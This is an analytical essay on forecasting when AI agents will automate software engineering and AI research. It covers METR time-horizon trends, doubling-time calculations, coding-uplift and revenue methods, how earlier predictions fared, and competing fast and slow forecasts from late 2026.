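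Time horizons may also be easier to extend at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, so extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models of early 2024 had horizons of only a few minutes, so part of the fast growth since then may come from this easier range, which models have already passed.

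METR is also running out of hard tasks. Only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. In *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) concluded from the wide interval for Opus 4.6 that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could be a statistical artefact. When METR added Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

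METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the update on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that requires judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

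Even an accurate horizon would not show how much of a job an agent can do. The human times are those of newcomers to a project, and METR adds that most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. A 50% horizon also does not mean that a model has an even chance on each task of that length. Over repeated attempts at tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

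### From 16 hours to a month of work

If a horizon is *H* hours now and doubles every *D* months, the time it takes to reach a target is

$$T = D \log_2 \frac{H_{\text{target}}}{H}$$

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is 3.4 doublings from 16 hours. Counting from the release of Mythos Preview in April 2026, agents would reach 167 hours in about 14 months (mid-2027) if the doubling time is four months, or in about 24 months (spring 2028) if it is seven. They would then have an even chance of completing a well-specified task that takes a newcomer a month.

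A company might want 80% reliability instead. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at four hours, two doublings below 16 hours. Or the company might want code that its maintainers would merge. In METR's review study, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about a sixth as long when measured by maintainers' decisions as when measured by tests. At that ratio, a 16-hour horizon would shrink to about two and a half hours.

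| Assumption | Months to a work-month (167 h) | Months to a work-year (2,000 h) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 h now, doubling every 4 months | 14 | 28 |
| 80% reliability: 4 h now, doubling every 4 months | 22 | 36 |
| Maintainers' approval: 2.6 h now, doubling every 4 months | 24 | 38 |
| 16 h now, doubling every 7 months | 24 | 49 |

Requiring 80% reliability adds eight months to both targets, and requiring maintainers' approval adds between ten and eleven. Each requirement delays every milestone by a fixed amount. Slower growth also adds about ten months to the first target, but 21 to the second. The difference between a constant delay and slower growth hardly matters for a forecast one year ahead, but it can matter more than anything else for a forecast of full automation. There is little evidence on which of the two applies, but neither METR's review study nor its comparison of messy and clean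 tasks established slower growth.

Forecasters can also allow for the gap by requiring a very long time horizon. Kokotajlo used to require an 80% time horizon of three years for an automated coder. In April 2026 he cut this to one year because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, that change alone brings his forecast date forward by about six months.

An increase in time horizon from four hours to a work-year takes about nine doublings, or 36 months if each doubling takes four months. The nine doublings would take about 24 months if each took 10% less time than the one before, and 54 months if each took 10% more. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing a parameter of this kind in the AI Futures Project's model could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The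 available data cannot settle the parameter's value because they stop at horizons of about 16 hours.

### Missing abilities, coding uplift and revenue

In their second method, "benchmarks and gaps", the AI 2027 forecasters first estimated when AI would saturate a benchmark of AI research tasks. They then added time for each ability the benchmark did not test, such as handling a large codebase or working without ready-made feedback. Suppose AI will saturate the benchmark in 12 months and three missing abilities need another 3, 6 and 9 months. The forecast is 30 months if developers work on the abilities one after another, or 21 months if they work on all three at once.

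This method makes the forecaster list what the tests leave out, but the added times are mostly guesses, because an ability without a benchmark has no trend to extend. Some of the missing abilities may also improve before the benchmark is saturated, in which case adding their full times counts the same progress twice.

By August 2026, the AI Futures Project preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up an AI company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the group assumes that the excess over 1 grows exponentially. With a current uplift of *U*, the time to a target is

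$$T = D \log_2 \frac{U_{\text{target}} - 1}{U - 1}$$

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling time of five months for the uplift's excess over 1. That excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and puts the automated coder in the spring of 2028. If the current uplift is only 1.2, near the top of what METR's follow-up experiment found, the growth takes 33 months and the date moves to 2029.

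The growth rate comes largely from surveys of Anthropic's employees, whose reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. At that rate, the excess over 1 doubles every two months. The group lengthened the doubling time to five months to account for an unusually strong model and other researchers' opinions. However, the two uplift figures come from different surveys, and the earlier one is a median among heavy users of Claude Code, while the later one is a geometric mean. Developers in METR's first trial also misjudged whether AI was speeding them up.

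Uplift reflects some of the difficulties of real repositories, since engineers lose time when an agent misunderstands their code. Whether its trend continues depends on the work that remains. If agents do a share *f* of the coding instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed, the uplift is 1/(1 − *f*). An uplift of 2 then requires agents to do half the coding, and an uplift of 20 requires 95%. If the last tenth depends on unwritten knowledge of a project, uplift could stall near 10 even if agents do everything else perfectly. The AI Futures Project's full model therefore includes a parameter for how many such hard tasks remain once agents can do most of the others.

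The group's third method uses revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Customers pay for agents that help them, so revenue reflects some things that tests don't measure. But it also depends on prices, the supply of computing power and spending by customers who never write code.

All three methods gave similar dates for the automated coder, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. But the same people chose the inputs for each method, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured values that fitted their existing views. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than similar dates from three independent groups would be.

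### How earlier forecasts turned out

AI 2027 predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. The best score was 74.9% in August 2025 and 80.9% in February 2026, so the prediction was at least half a year too early.

Progress on the scenario's wider predictions has also been slower than forecast. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the scenario's writers put progress at about two thirds of the pace they had predicted. In August they put it at 70% to 90%. By then they had dropped expired predictions from the calculation, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so the two estimates are not strictly comparable. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028.

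Other forecasters have underestimated progress. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one in five chance that it would be below 15. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, and Mythos Preview had passed 15 hours by May. Cotra wrote in March that her forecast already looked much too conservative, though she warned that the new estimates were very noisy.

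Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a bolder prediction whose deadline has not yet passed. At Davos in January 2026, he said the industry was six to twelve months away from AI handling most software engineering from start to finish, according to Observer. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October. Agents usually do better on shorter tasks, so they may already complete most tasks by number. They are less likely to do most of the work as measured by time, which seems closer to what Amodei meant.

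Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose more slowly than AI 2027 predicted, while time horizons grew faster than Cotra predicted, so these cases do not point to a single bias that a forecaster could correct.

### Contest results as an early warning

Contest results would help to date progress on repositories if one followed the other after a regular delay. Different pairs of results suggest quite different delays:

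- AlphaCode matched the median Codeforces competitor in 2022. More than two years passed before a model resolved half of SWE-bench Verified, and that model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was weak at contests.
- o3 passed the gold threshold on the IOI 2024 problems in early 2025, when the best scores on Verified were already well above half. They reached 80.9% about a year later.
- OpenAI's ensemble solved every ICPC problem in September 2025. The top score on the SWE-bench Pro leaderboard was still only 61.5% thirteen months later.

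The length of the delay depends on which repository score someone treats as equivalent to a given contest result, and that choice is largely arbitrary.

Contest results may have provided a different kind of warning by showing that reinforcement learning with automatic checks worked very well wherever developers had enough problems to train on. DeepSeek had done little such training on software engineering, so a reader of its R1 report in January 2025 could reasonably have expected repository scores to rise once developers had enough training environments. The contest results did not indicate how long that would take.

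### The fast and slow views in late 2026

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, February 2026 | 99% of AI research and development automated | About 2032 | – |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 | – |
| Eli Lifland, April 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2030 | – |
| Brendan Halstead, August 2026 | Automated coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 | Development as fast as is technically feasible |
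| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |

The shift in November came mainly from METR's study of Anthropic, for which METR spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models had gained about 29 points a year on an internal capability index since October 2025, up from 15 before. That is 1.9 times as fast (interval 1.5 to 2.8), although other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI's contribution to the research accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026.

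Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer that AI is now speeding up progress 1.7-fold, five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. METR's estimates imply a similar increase of 0.72 (80% of 0.9). Lifland and colleagues define a superhuman AI researcher as one so good that a company would rather have only its AIs than the world's best human researchers without AI. Such a system would almost certainly have to program too, so their forecast implies an automated coder by the end of 2027. Their various methods put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028.

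Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on Epoch AI's index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 15 points a year, horizons double every four months, as in the worked example, and the 3.4 doublings from 16 hours to a work-month take 14 months. Growth of 29 points a year shortens the doubling time to about two months and the total to seven. However, Anthropic's index differs from Epoch AI's, and nobody knows whether the rule holds for models beyond the range of METR's tests.

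The study has limits, and outsiders cannot fully check it. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% estimate from the public version. The blogger Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is clear only when the analysis includes unreleased models. Most of the tests in Anthropic's index also have clear goals and checkable results, and models were already strongest at that kind of work. Zvi broadly accepts the study, but in *Quickly, There’s No Time* he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

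The case for slower progress rests on how agents perform inside AI companies. Naam estimates that agents are 80% reliable only on tasks of up to about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in their favour for ambiguous or impossible requests. He calculates that a forecast based on capability indexes and METR's horizons would overstate these task lengths by a factor of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and someone who knows the project can be up to ten times as fast. Correcting for a tenfold difference in speed would still leave the forecast three to four times too long.

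A constant 33-fold difference is five doublings, or 20 months at four months each. Naam argues that the difference is growing, which would be far more serious for the fast forecasts. OpenAI's published figures allow a rough check. From March to October 2026, its agents' estimated success rate without help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A logistic curve through the middle of each range gives these horizons:

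| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 min | 2.2 h | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min | 19 months |

The same data can therefore support both sides. At the 50% level, OpenAI's agents improved almost as fast as models do on METR's tasks, and at that rate they would reach a work-month in the spring of 2029. At the 80% level they barely improved, and at that rate they would reach a work-month around 2041. The 80% values are much less certain because they lie far below the two-hour minimum of the tasks used here. Researchers may also have given the agents harder tasks as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress.

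Marcus objects more generally in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate gives no information about reliability. METR replies that the trends at 50% and 80% success are very similar on its tasks. It has no comparable evidence at 99%, because measuring that would take many more tasks, most of them very short. If OpenAI's figures are right, the similarity on METR's tasks may not extend to everyday research work.

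Agents' success at OpenAI also varied with the kind of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks writing code to run models efficiently. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates of 69% for communication tasks and 43% for building research infrastructure. The average can therefore rise because agents improve at work that an automated coder would not need to do, while the company still depends on engineers for its most difficult code.
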